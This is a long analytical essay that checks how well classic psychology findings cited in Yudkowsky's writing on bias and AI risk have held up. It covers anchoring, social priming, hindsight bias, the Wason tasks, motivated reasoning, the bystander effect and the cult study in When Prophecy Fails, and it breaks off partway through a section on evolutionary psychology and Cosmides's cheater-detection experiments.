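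The older explanation is also in doubt. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence that people adjust steadily away from an anchor in one direction. Anchoring is therefore a large, repeatable effect with no agreed explanation. This weakens Yudkowsky's essay more than the biases chapter. A forecaster can guard against anchoring without knowing its cause, but the essay relied on a particular cause to argue that any idea a person encounters brings to mind information that supports it.

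### "Limit 12 per customer"

The chapter and the essay both say that a supermarket sign reading "Limit 12 per customer" makes people buy more. Their source is *An Anchoring and Adjustment Model of Purchase Quantity Decisions*, in which Wansink, Kent and Hoch (1998) report a field experiment with discounted soup in Iowa. Shoppers bought 3.3 cans on average when there was no limit and 7 when the limit was 12.

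Brian Wansink's case later became one of the best-known examples of research misconduct in the social sciences. In 2018 his employer, Cornell University, concluded that he had misreported data, used problematic statistics and failed to keep proper records, and he resigned. Retraction Watch counted eight retractions by March 2018, two of them for the same paper (*Caught Our Notice*, 2018). In one notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2017), Wansink and his co-authors admitted that they had misdescribed the design and sample size, used an inadequate statistical procedure and mislabelled a graph.

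These findings concern Wansink's later work, and the bibliographic record of the soup paper, which he wrote with two co-authors, shows no retraction. But a result that rests on Wansink's data needs a large direct replication, and nobody seems to have run one, so the verdict is "not properly retested".

Even if the result is correct, anchoring may not be the reason for it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a limit suggests the price is so good that some shoppers would otherwise clear the shelf. Yudkowsky wrote that stores keep putting the signs up because they work, but a store selling soup at a loss may just want to limit its losses. The essay also leaves out a finding reported in the paper's abstract, that shoppers who thought of their own usual quantity could counter the effect.

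### Faster recognition of words

Semantic priming is among the most reliable effects in psychology. Subjects press one button if a string of letters is a word and another if it is not, and they respond faster to "nurse" after seeing "doctor". Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012) write in *Priming of Social Distance* that hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated such effects.

Semantic priming is reliable, though the effect is tiny. Pashler and colleagues calculated a d of 0.06 for one careful study, in which 80 people each gave 80 responses in each condition. Such studies can detect small effects because every subject sees both related and unrelated words many times, so differences in speed between people cancel out. In *There’s Nothing Social about Social Priming*, Sherman and Rivers (2021) calculated from their own data that the usual design needed only 17 people for an 80% chance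 of detecting semantic priming, compared with 602 if each person had made a single response.

### The walking study

Social priming experiments seldom had this advantage. In the most famous one, published in 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows told 30 New York University students that they were taking a language test. The students unscrambled words to make sentences. For half of them, some of the words were associated with old age, such as "wrinkle", "bingo" and "Florida", but none mentioned slowness. A confederate with a hidden stopwatch then timed them as they walked 9.75 metres down the corridor. Gilmore (2024) reports in *Priming effect* that students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A second study with another 30 students gave a similar result. In a separate check, only 1 of 19 students noticed any connection between the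 words and old age.

With 15 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true d is about 1.06. Pashler and colleagues thought it odd that social priming would be so much stronger than semantic priming. For words to slow someone's walk, they must first bring old age to mind, which is semantic priming. The idea of old age must then suggest slowness, and that must affect how the person moves. An effect should normally get weaker with each added step.

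In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, timing them with infrared sensors. The students who had read old-age words took 6.27 seconds on average and the others 6.39, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.7 seconds faster to about 0.5 seconds slower. This rules out the original difference of nearly a second, but not a small effect.

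Doyen and colleagues then tested whether experimenters might cause the slowing. They recruited ten new experimenters and told half to expect primed students to walk slowly and the other half to expect them to walk fast. This time the experimenters knew which students had read the old-age words. When they expected slowness, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for primed students and 6.52 for the others. When they expected speed, there was almost no difference (6.07 and 6.01). The experimenters' stopwatch times were less accurate than the sensors, and those who expected speed recorded 5.8 seconds for primed students and 6.43 for the rest.

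This second experiment shows that expectations can produce the result, but not that they did so in 1996. It was also small, with 50 students. Bargh replied that his experimenter had not known which words each student received. Yong (2012), in *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor*, reported the objection that the same experimenter had packed the envelopes and could have studied their contents. It isn't clear from the published paper whether the experimenter knew.

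### Kahneman's letter and the later record

Kahneman had a stake in the dispute because his 2011 bestseller, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, presents priming studies as established fact. In *Kahneman's Open Letter to Priming Researchers*, sent to the leading researchers on 26 September 2012, he called their field "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research". But he described himself as a general believer and doubted that outsiders had the skill to replicate such subtle effects. He therefore proposed that five established laboratories each choose a recent result they trusted and have a neighbouring laboratory repeat it, with a public commitment to publish the results whatever they were.

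The laboratories never did this, but other teams tested many of the claims. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia test than people who thought about football hooligans. A replication in many laboratories found a difference of 0.14%, according to FORRT's entry for *The relation between perception and behavior*. Pashler and colleagues repeated two experiments in which plotting points far apart on graph paper had supposedly made people feel less close to their families and changed their estimates of the calories in food. They found neither effect.

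*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, by Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Only 12 of the replications (17%) were significant in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 that included at least one of the original authors, and none were among the 52 by independent teams. Original authors may know details that a paper leaves out, as Kahneman supposed. They may also have chosen easier findings to repeat, or been more likely to let their hopes influence the work. Whatever the reason, an effect that appears only when its discoverers take part cannot support claims about what people do in a supermarket or a polling station.

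Defenders of priming point to the large published literature. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies and found an average effect size (d) of about 0.33 to 0.35, according to Replication Index, a blog on the credibility of psychological research. If journals mostly publish successes, the average would look like this even without a real effect. A 2023 meta-analysis by Wenhao Dai and colleagues supports that suspicion, since the preregistered studies it included had an average d of 0.02.

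Another defence is that priming works only on certain people or in certain circumstances. Bargh cited follow-up studies in which old-age words slowed only people who were self-conscious, or only those who liked the elderly. Gelman (2016), in *Priming effects replicate just fine thanks*, replied that each study had examined a different condition, and that chance alone would make some of these results significant.

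The evidence against the walking study's effect is less conclusive than the study's reputation as a failure suggests. In Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack combined 15 tests published by 2012. After he corrected for publication bias, the average effect size (d) was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true value were 0.42, a study with 30 students would reach significance about 20% of the time, and two such studies would both succeed about 4% of the time. Schimmack also found a failure that came before Doyen's. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and colleagues obtained non-significant effects of 0.25 and 0.29, but their paper concentrated on a different comparison that had worked.

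FORRT's *Replications & Reversals* lists the walking effect as reversed. Nobody has run the 400-person study that could settle whether a small effect exists, so the evidence of failure is stronger for social priming claims as a group than for this experiment. The group's boundaries are vague, and Sherman and Rivers object that critics have never defined "social priming" and that social psychologists also invented several priming tasks that replicate well. Those tasks mostly measure quick responses over many trials, while the essays on rationality drew their more dramatic conclusions from studies that did not.

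### Who relied on social priming

Yudkowsky did not cite the walking study or anything like it in the chapter or in *Priming and Contamination*. The essay relies on semantic priming, anchoring and the soup experiment. Yudkowsky correctly says that a single fleeting image can prime related words for recognition, but his conclusion that all it takes is "one quick flash, and the bottom line is already decided" goes far beyond these findings.

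He gave no evidence for several steps between those two statements. The flash would have to bring supporting thoughts to mind but not opposing ones, and those thoughts would have to last more than a few seconds and outweigh everything else the person knows. When a reader questioned the first step in the comments, someone replied that a question about 5°C primes "cold" more than "hot". That is the selective accessibility result again, but in ordinary semantic priming, opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are close associates, and each makes the other easier to recognise.

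The blogger Scott Alexander went further in *Never Leave Your Room* (2009), an essay on Less Wrong that links to Yudkowsky's. He suggested that, because of priming, any chance event can "hijack your judgment and personality" for a few minutes, and supported this with these studies:

- People who saw a briefcase behaved more competitively in a game about dividing money.
- Dutch children shared more sweets after seeing St Nicholas's hat, and refused to share after seeing a toy shop's logo.
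- People rated the Bush administration's policies at 3.75 out of 5 after a subliminal glimpse of "911" or "WTC", compared with 2.1 after random characters.
- In Arizona in 2000, people who voted in schools were more likely to support spending on education, and a laboratory study with pictures of schools gave the same result.

Alexander advised readers to make important decisions somewhere neutral and stick to them. The advice is harmless, but most of the evidence for it is of a kind that independent teams have failed to reproduce. The Arizona result is different because it comes from real votes. Alexander put the effect at about three percentage points after the researchers had adjusted for differences between neighbourhoods. Such adjustments can miss relevant differences, and the laboratory study meant to confirm the cause has the usual weaknesses of such studies. A member of the Less Wrong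 team later removed the essay from the site's recommendations.

### Believing what one is told

In a separate line of research, experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it. Yudkowsky described these experiments in an October 2007 essay, "Do We Believe Everything We're Told?" Gilbert attributed this view to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, rejecting a falsehood takes extra effort, and a distracted person may fail to make that effort.

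Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone tested this in 1993 with reports of two robberies that scrolled across a screen. Subjects knew that the text in red was false. For some, the false details made one crime sound worse, and for others they made it sound milder. Subjects who could concentrate recommended similar prison terms, about seven years after the harsher details and six after the milder ones. Those who also had to watch for a certain digit recommended 11.15 and 5.83 years, respectively.

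In an earlier experiment, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Malone taught people invented definitions of Hopi words, such as that a monishna is a star, and then told them whether each was true or false. Interruptions made people misremember false definitions as true, but did not make them misremember true ones as false.

Later experiments have narrowed this finding. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov argued in 2005 that the false statements were uninformative. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells a person almost nothing, so there is little to remember. When they used statements whose falsehood was informative, interruptions no longer caused people to remember them as true. In 2022 Marion Vorms and colleagues published a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment that varied how plausible the statements were. Interrupted subjects tended to remember plausible falsehoods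 as true, as Gilbert had found, but tended to treat implausible statements as false.

Myrto Pantazi, Mikhail Kissine and Olivier Klein used the crime reports again in 2018 and found that false details affected people's judgements even when nothing distracted them. That supports Yudkowsky's practical warning about reading falsehoods but not the theory behind it, in which people fail to reject falsehoods because they are distracted. The finding "holds but means something narrower", because people who are told that a plausible statement is false often still use it, but they don't automatically believe everything they understand.

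### The Terminator problem

Yudkowsky wrote in October 2007 that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought that even people who rejected these stories would start from them and adjust too little. He called arguing from such stories the logical fallacy of generalisation from fictional evidence.

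None of the four effects in the table supports well the claim that films about killer robots shape people's views on AI policy. Anchoring requires a number to compare with an estimate, and such a film doesn't supply one. Semantic priming fades quickly, while people see a film years before they discuss AI policy. Social priming might have explained how a passing cue could change a considered opinion, but it is the effect that failed to replicate. Gilbert's work gives some support, though if implausibility keeps people from believing what they see, they should disbelieve the time travel and perhaps the robot army too.

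Research on what people learn from fiction provides better evidence. In 2009 Andrew Butler and colleagues showed students clips from historical films that contained errors, and gave them accurate texts on the same subjects. On a test of the texts a week later, students often gave the film's version, in some conditions about half the time. A specific warning about each error greatly reduced these mistakes, but a general warning that films can be inaccurate did not. People may likewise pick up the background assumptions of a film about AI, such as that a dangerous machine would be angry or would need a body, without believing the plot. Nobody has tested this directly with *Terminator*, as Butler's team did with history films.

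Surveys can't easily show whether films change people's views of AI. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had watched more films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people who already worried about such weapons may have been more interested in the films.

Yudkowsky's logical objection to using fiction as evidence does not depend on experimental results. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good story, so even many similar plots are not a sample of what AI systems tend to do. The objection applies equally to someone who expects robot armies because of *Terminator* and to someone who dismisses a warning because it sounds like the film, since that resemblance does not make the warning less likely to be true.

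## Hindsight bias, motivated reasoning and bystander apathy

Yudkowsky thought people prepare badly for new dangers partly because disasters look obvious afterwards. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. People who see few surprises in the past may expect few in the future.

### The Gurkhas and the drawbridge

In the experiment Yudkowsky described, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Four groups each learned a different outcome, such as a British victory or a stalemate, and a fifth group learned none. Each group that learned an outcome gave it a higher probability than the other groups did.

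Yudkowsky credits this experiment to Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth in both the chapter and his essay *Hindsight bias*, but it comes from a paper that Fischhoff published alone in 1975. Fischhoff and Beyth published a different study that year. They asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. The wrong citation matters little, since both papers support Yudkowsky's point.

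*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated another experiment from Fischhoff's paper with 890 people. Participants who knew the outcome still showed hindsight bias when they tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. In a second study, 608 people judged how likely the result of a scientific experiment was to recur. FORRT gives the average effect size (d) as 0.40.

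FORRT's entry for Fischhoff's 1975 paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failed replications alongside Chen's successful one. The failures include a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias*. But hindsight bias also appears in many other tasks. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found an average d of 0.39. A 1991 meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. The verdict on hindsight bias is "holds", although Fischhoff's historical passages may not produce it every time.

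Yudkowsky's legal example has less support. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked mock jurors whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that could block a river and cause a flood. The city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. The figure was 56% among those who were also instructed to avoid hindsight bias.

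Some of that shift could be reasonable, because a flood is evidence that the risk was high. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly risk was equally likely to be 2% or 14%, which averages 8%. A flood is seven times as likely if the risk was 14%, so after learning of one, the juror should think there is a 7/8 chance that the risk was 14%. The average then rises to 12.5%, above the legal threshold. But the juror would be wrong to assume that the city could have known this before the flood.

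No one has properly retested the trial experiment. The closest large study is on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20. They again found that people rated the same decision more favourably when it had succeeded.

None of these experiments tested whether hindsight bias makes people neglect future dangers. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) mentions a future full of surprises only as a possible result of the bias "in the extreme". Someone who thinks past disasters were easy to foresee might look harder for the next one rather than neglect it.

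Yudkowsky's related argument about prevention is sounder. He wrote that NASA could have prevented the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 only by acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the shuttle's rubber seals. This argument rests on the number of false alarms, so it would be true even if nobody had hindsight bias. It helps explain why preventing a disaster takes more work than it seems to afterwards, but it's weak evidence about why people ignored AI risk.

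### Testing what one expects to be true

Peter Wason told students in 1960 that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear that both fitted, and announce that rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order.

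Yudkowsky correctly reports that 21% of the students found the rule, but this counts only those whose first announcement was correct (6 of 29). Students who were wrong could keep testing and try again. He concluded that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs and avoid evidence that could disprove them.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha challenged this interpretation in 1987. They pointed out that testing a case one expects to fit can still disprove a guess. If Wason's rule had been "three consecutive even numbers", a student who suspected "numbers increasing by two" and tried 3-5-7 would have learned that the guess was wrong. The strategy failed in Wason's experiment because his rule was so broad that it included every set the student's guess allowed.

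When a trait is rare, testing the cases expected to have it is often the faster way to find a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mushroom species are poisonous, and a guidebook marks 100 species as poisonous but is right about only 80 of them. The other 20 poisonous species are among the 900 it marks as safe. Testing a species marked poisonous has a 20% chance of revealing an error, compared with 2.2% (20/900) for one marked safe.

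However, the errors that are easier to find may matter less. Throwing away an edible mushroom wastes a little food, while eating a poisonous one could be fatal. A company that tested only the AI systems it suspected of being dangerous would likewise miss any dangers in the systems it trusted. Klayman and Ha's argument therefore supports testing expected cases as a general strategy, but not as the only check on a claim of safety.

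Small changes to Wason's task also make it much easier. Ryan Tweney and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 60% of students were right on their first try when they had to find two rules, one for sets called "DAX" and one for all other sets, called "MED". Wason's finding "holds but means something narrower". People mostly test cases they expect to fit their guess, but this is often sensible and doesn't show that they want to protect their beliefs.

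### Arguments on gun control

People have more reason to protect a political belief than a guess about numbers. As evidence that people protect political beliefs, Yudkowsky relied on two experiments in which the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, spent more effort arguing against the others, and preferred to read sources on their own side. Their views became more extreme after they read arguments from both sides. These tendencies were greater among students who felt strongly about the issue or knew more about politics.

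Yudkowsky cited the finding about knowledge to support his warning that people may turn a list of biases against any argument they dislike. He developed the warning in a 2007 essay, "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People". There he noted that Taber and Lodge had confirmed all six of their own hypotheses, and told readers that if they dismissed the study as confirmation bias, he had just harmed them by teaching them the term.

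Researchers have often found that people rate arguments they agree with more highly, though this need not be a bias. Someone with good grounds for a belief should suspect that a new argument against it contains an error. An experienced physicist, for example, can reasonably look harder for mistakes in a design for a perpetual motion machine than in one for an ordinary engine. Scrutiny becomes a bias when it exceeds what a person's evidence justifies, and that excess is harder to measure than a difference in ratings.

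The evidence for polarisation is much weaker. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on the death penalty. Both supporters and opponents said their views had become more extreme, but the experiment relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. In 1996, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao compared attitudes before and after reading and found that polarisation was not the usual result. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in three large survey experiments, published in 2018, and found that people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

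In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more confident that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it had not, a result that became known as the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none reliably backfired. Nyhan later worked with them on a study in which corrections made Donald Trump's supporters more accurate about the facts without changing their opinion of him. Both the backfire effect and polarisation from balanced evidence have failed as general claims, although some people may react that way on some issues.

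### Whether knowledge makes bias worse

In 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues published what seemed to be strong support for Yudkowsky's warning. They gave Americans an easily misread table of figures showing either whether a skin cream worked or whether a gun ban reduced crime. People who were better with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately, but they read the gun ban table more accurately mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported that they had looked for the same pattern in a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

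Taber and Lodge measured political knowledge, which is different from numerical skill. Caitlin Drummond and Fischhoff found in 2017 that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political lines on climate change and stem cell research. They found little sign of this on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which had not divided the parties in the same way. Better-informed people may simply know more about what their side believes. The verdict on the claim that more knowledgeable people are more biased is "mixed".

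None of these studies taught people about biases and then checked whether they became worse at changing their minds. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge came closer in 2019 with a training game on confirmation bias. Business students worked on a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the training. Those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior answer that fitted the case's initial hypothesis. Yudkowsky's advice to examine one's own arguments as hard as anyone else's is still sensible, but the little direct evidence available suggests that learning about a bias can help.

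Motivated reasoning can keep people from accepting an argument about AI risk only if they have heard it, and few people had in 2006. It might explain more about disagreement among people who know the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters who were worried about AI discuss the risk with sceptical forecasters for about two months. At the end, the median worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The groups barely converged, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but they didn't move further apart. They also disagreed about how the world generally works, so the gap doesn't prove that either group was protecting a belief it wanted to hold.

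### The smoke and the seizure

Yudkowsky's last explanation for neglect is bystander apathy, also called the bystander effect. He wrote that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present, "not only individually, but collectively". The two experiments he cites differ on whether a group as a whole is less likely to act than a person alone.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each subject, a New York University student, alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom. One voice mentioned a tendency to have seizures, and later began to choke and call for help. The victim and all other participants were recordings, so the subject could not find out how anyone else was reacting. The researchers timed how long the subject took to leave the room and report the emergency.

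According to the chapter, a single bystander helped 85% of the time and five bystanders helped 31% of the time. The second figure is how often one subject helped while believing that four others were listening, not how often a victim would get help from a group of five. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%.

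| People who could hear the seizure | Chance that a given person helped before it ended | Chance that at least one would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The victim's chance of getting help before the seizure ended was therefore almost the same in all three cases. Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote. They also pointed out that help would have come later from the larger group. After 45 seconds, about half of the subjects who thought they were the only listener had responded, but none of those who thought there were five listeners had. This delay could matter a lot in a real seizure, but it isn't the collective failure that Yudkowsky described.

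The smoke experiment gives him more support because it used real groups. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of students who were alone reported it (18 of 24), but someone reported it in only 38% of groups of three (3 of 8). If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), so the students must have influenced each other. It is less certain that a group was less likely to report smoke than a single person. With only eight groups, they would do at least this badly about 7% of the time even if there were no difference.

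When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, only 10% of students reported it. The likely cause is pluralistic ignorance, in which people look to others to learn whether something is wrong and are misled by each other's outward calm. Subjects in the seizure experiment couldn't see each other, so the likely cause there is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because someone else might.

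### When strangers step in

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about 0.35 standard deviations. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies and sometimes disappeared.

An earlier experiment by Peter Fischer illustrates this. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to the British Psychological Society, when the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and looked dangerous, 44% of those who were alone helped, compared with 40% of those who had company. Serious danger may make an emergency easier to recognise, and it gives a would-be rescuer more reason to want other people nearby.

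Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) used security camera recordings to study how often victims of public violence get help. *Would I be Helped?* covers 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and between three and four of them intervened. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of conflicts, and the odds of this rose by a factor of 1.10 with each additional bystander.

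On average, 3.76 of 16.29 bystanders (23%) intervened, yet most victims got help. If 16 people each had an independent 23% chance of acting, at least one would act in over 98% of conflicts. The actual figure was lower, which is unsurprising because some crowds were small and people react to each other.

These results don't refute the bystander effect, because Philpot and colleagues did not measure how the same people would have behaved alone. They counted anyone outside the original conflict as a bystander, so some of those who stepped in may have been friends of the people fighting. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene* adds that gestures as slight as a calming touch counted as intervening, and that the footage came from nightlife areas where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The bystander effect holds in a narrower sense. One person is often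 less likely to help when others are present, but a victim is not generally worse off in a crowd.

AI risk also needs more helpers than a seizure does. One student can fetch an assistant, but reducing AI risk takes research, money and political support from many people. Five listeners who each have a 31% chance of helping would provide 1.55 helpers on average, compared with 0.85 from a lone listener and 4.25 if all five felt solely responsible. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore leave a large shared problem short of help even when someone will almost certainly act.

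Pluralistic ignorance seems a plausible reason for some of the early inaction. In 2006 AI risk was ambiguous, like the smoke in the experiments, and hardly anyone prominent seemed worried. But the experiments lasted minutes, while people had years to discuss AI and find out what others thought. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement's effect on public concern would be hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

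Other people's calm can also be evidence of safety, but it shows very little if they haven't examined the risk. If a thousand engineers have examined a bridge and still drive over it, a passer-by has good reason to think it safe. Yudkowsky's warning is useful when people are calm without having examined the risk, which was closer to the state of AI risk research when he wrote.

### The cult that supposedly doubled down

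The Sequences used another study of group behaviour to describe how believers respond when a prophecy fails. In December 1954, a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group covertly, along with paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that committed members kept their faith when nothing happened and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided doing. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts or with one's own actions.

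In a December 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Yudkowsky accepted that cults often become more fanatical after such shocks, but suggested a different cause. The doubters leave first, as the fastest atoms escape from a cooling gas, and no longer moderate the members who remain. If five members are 90% sure of a belief and five are 50% sure, the average is 70%. When the five doubters leave, the average rises to 90%, although nobody has changed their mind. His example was a member of Martin's group who walked out soon after the saucers failed to arrive.

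Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' own newly available notes. Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent out letters announcing the flood, and a UFO magazine had published one in September 1954, although the book said that apparently nobody had published any of them. Shortly before the date, two of the psychologists watched members try to convert a group of teenage boys, and described it in their notes as "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

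The psychologists also influenced what they were observing. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failed prophecy, he openly doubted her first explanation and left the house. He then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. After this, Martin wrote the message for which the group became famous, that their light had persuaded God to call off the flood.

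The group soon broke up, and Kelly found no later attempt by its leaders to spread the prophecy. His claim that Martin "recanted" is weaker. She told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that their spirits may have been lifted. These statements abandon the literal prediction, but they also reinterpret it without admitting a mistake. Melton had argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that religious groups commonly survive failed prophecies by reinterpreting them as spiritual events.

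Studies of other groups give little support to the idea that a failed prediction makes believers recruit harder. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden found in 1962 that a Pentecostal group did not start recruiting after the disaster it predicted did not happen. Yudkowsky cited the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975, as a group that survived a failed prediction. They did survive, but Kelly cites a 1989 study that found the failed prediction hurt recruitment by Dutch members.

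The five verdicts suit experiments better than a single case, but the book's account of Martin's group comes closest to "failed". Yudkowsky's alternative explanation doesn't fit well either, because it predicts that a smaller, more fervent group would remain, and Martin's group dissolved. The book does report the departure he mentioned, but that shows only that a doubter left.

Some of the other evidence for cognitive dissonance is also in doubt. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had repeated a standard experiment in which people write an essay against their own views. Writing the essay shifted people's attitudes, but those who felt free to refuse shifted no more than those who did not, contrary to the theory's prediction.

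The cult study doesn't explain why the public ignored AI risk, because it is about people who already believed a disaster was coming. Critics sometimes compare people who worry about AI to a doomsday cult, but the study provides no support for that comparison beyond the resemblance.

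## How evolutionary psychology tests its claims

Yudkowsky drew on evolutionary psychology to argue that a machine need not think like a human. Critics of the field question whether particular results replicate and whether any experiment on living people can show what evolution did.

### From an ancestral problem to a modern test

The best-known version of the field comes from Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, and John Tooby, an anthropologist, at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe the mind as "a set of information-processing machines" that natural selection designed to solve problems faced by hunter-gatherers. Their method has three steps:

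1. Identify an adaptive problem, meaning a condition that ancestors met again and again and that affected how many children they left. Predators are one example and dishonest partners another.
2. Work out what a mental mechanism would have to do to solve that problem with the information available at the time.
3. Test whether people today have a mechanism with those features.

An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce. A by-product accompanies an adaptation but was not useful itself, and noise is random variation. Confer and colleagues (2010) use fears as an example in their defence of the field, also titled *Evolutionary Psychology*. If fear of snakes is an adaptation, fear of harmless snakes is a by-product, and a rare fear of sunlight is noise.

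A module is a mechanism specialised for one problem or a narrow range of problems. Tooby and Cosmides (2000) argue that the mind must have many modules because no single procedure could solve every adaptive problem. For example, a rule for choosing ripe fruit would not help someone choose a friend. In a review, Cosmides and Tooby (2013) compare modules to expert systems, which are computer programs with built-in knowledge of one subject. Buller (2000), a philosopher and critic of the field, cites their estimate that the mind contains "hundreds or thousands" of modules.

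Natural selection works slowly, so modules should suit past environments better than present ones. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a baby who cries when left alone in the dark. A baby in a modern suburb is in no danger from hyenas, but its brain evolved where predators were a threat.

### Looking for cheaters

Cosmides's most famous experiments began with the problem of exchanging favours. In mathematical models of evolution, individuals who help everyone leave fewer descendants than cheaters, who accept help and give none. Cooperation can survive if people stop helping cheaters, which requires noticing them. Cosmides therefore predicted that people would be much better at finding cheaters than at solving other problems with the same logical form.

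She tested this with Peter Wason's selection task, a different puzzle from his number rule. The subject sees four cards with a fact on each side, and must choose which to turn over to see whether any of them breaks a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Only a card with P and without Q breaks the rule, so the right choice is the card showing P and the card showing not-Q. When the cards show letters and numbers, fewer than a quarter of people usually get this right.

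*Leda Cosmides and the Wason Selection Task*, a University of Pennsylvania course page, describes her best-known rule, "if a man eats cassava root, he has a tattoo on his face". In one version of the story, cassava is an aphrodisiac that only married men may eat, and a tattoo shows that a man is married. In another, the same rule is just a fact about an unfamiliar people. Cosmides published the experiment, which used 24 students, in 1989.

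| Type of rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, with a benefit some men may not take | 75% |
| Unfamiliar, stated as a fact | 21% |
| Letters and numbers | 25% |
| Familiar, such as taking the subway to Boston | 46% |

She also reversed the rule, so that it said that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. The logical choice is then to check tattooed men and men who eat something else. Most students still checked the cassava eaters and the men without tattoos. Skill at logic can't explain that choice, because it would catch cheaters but could not reveal a breach of the rule as stated.

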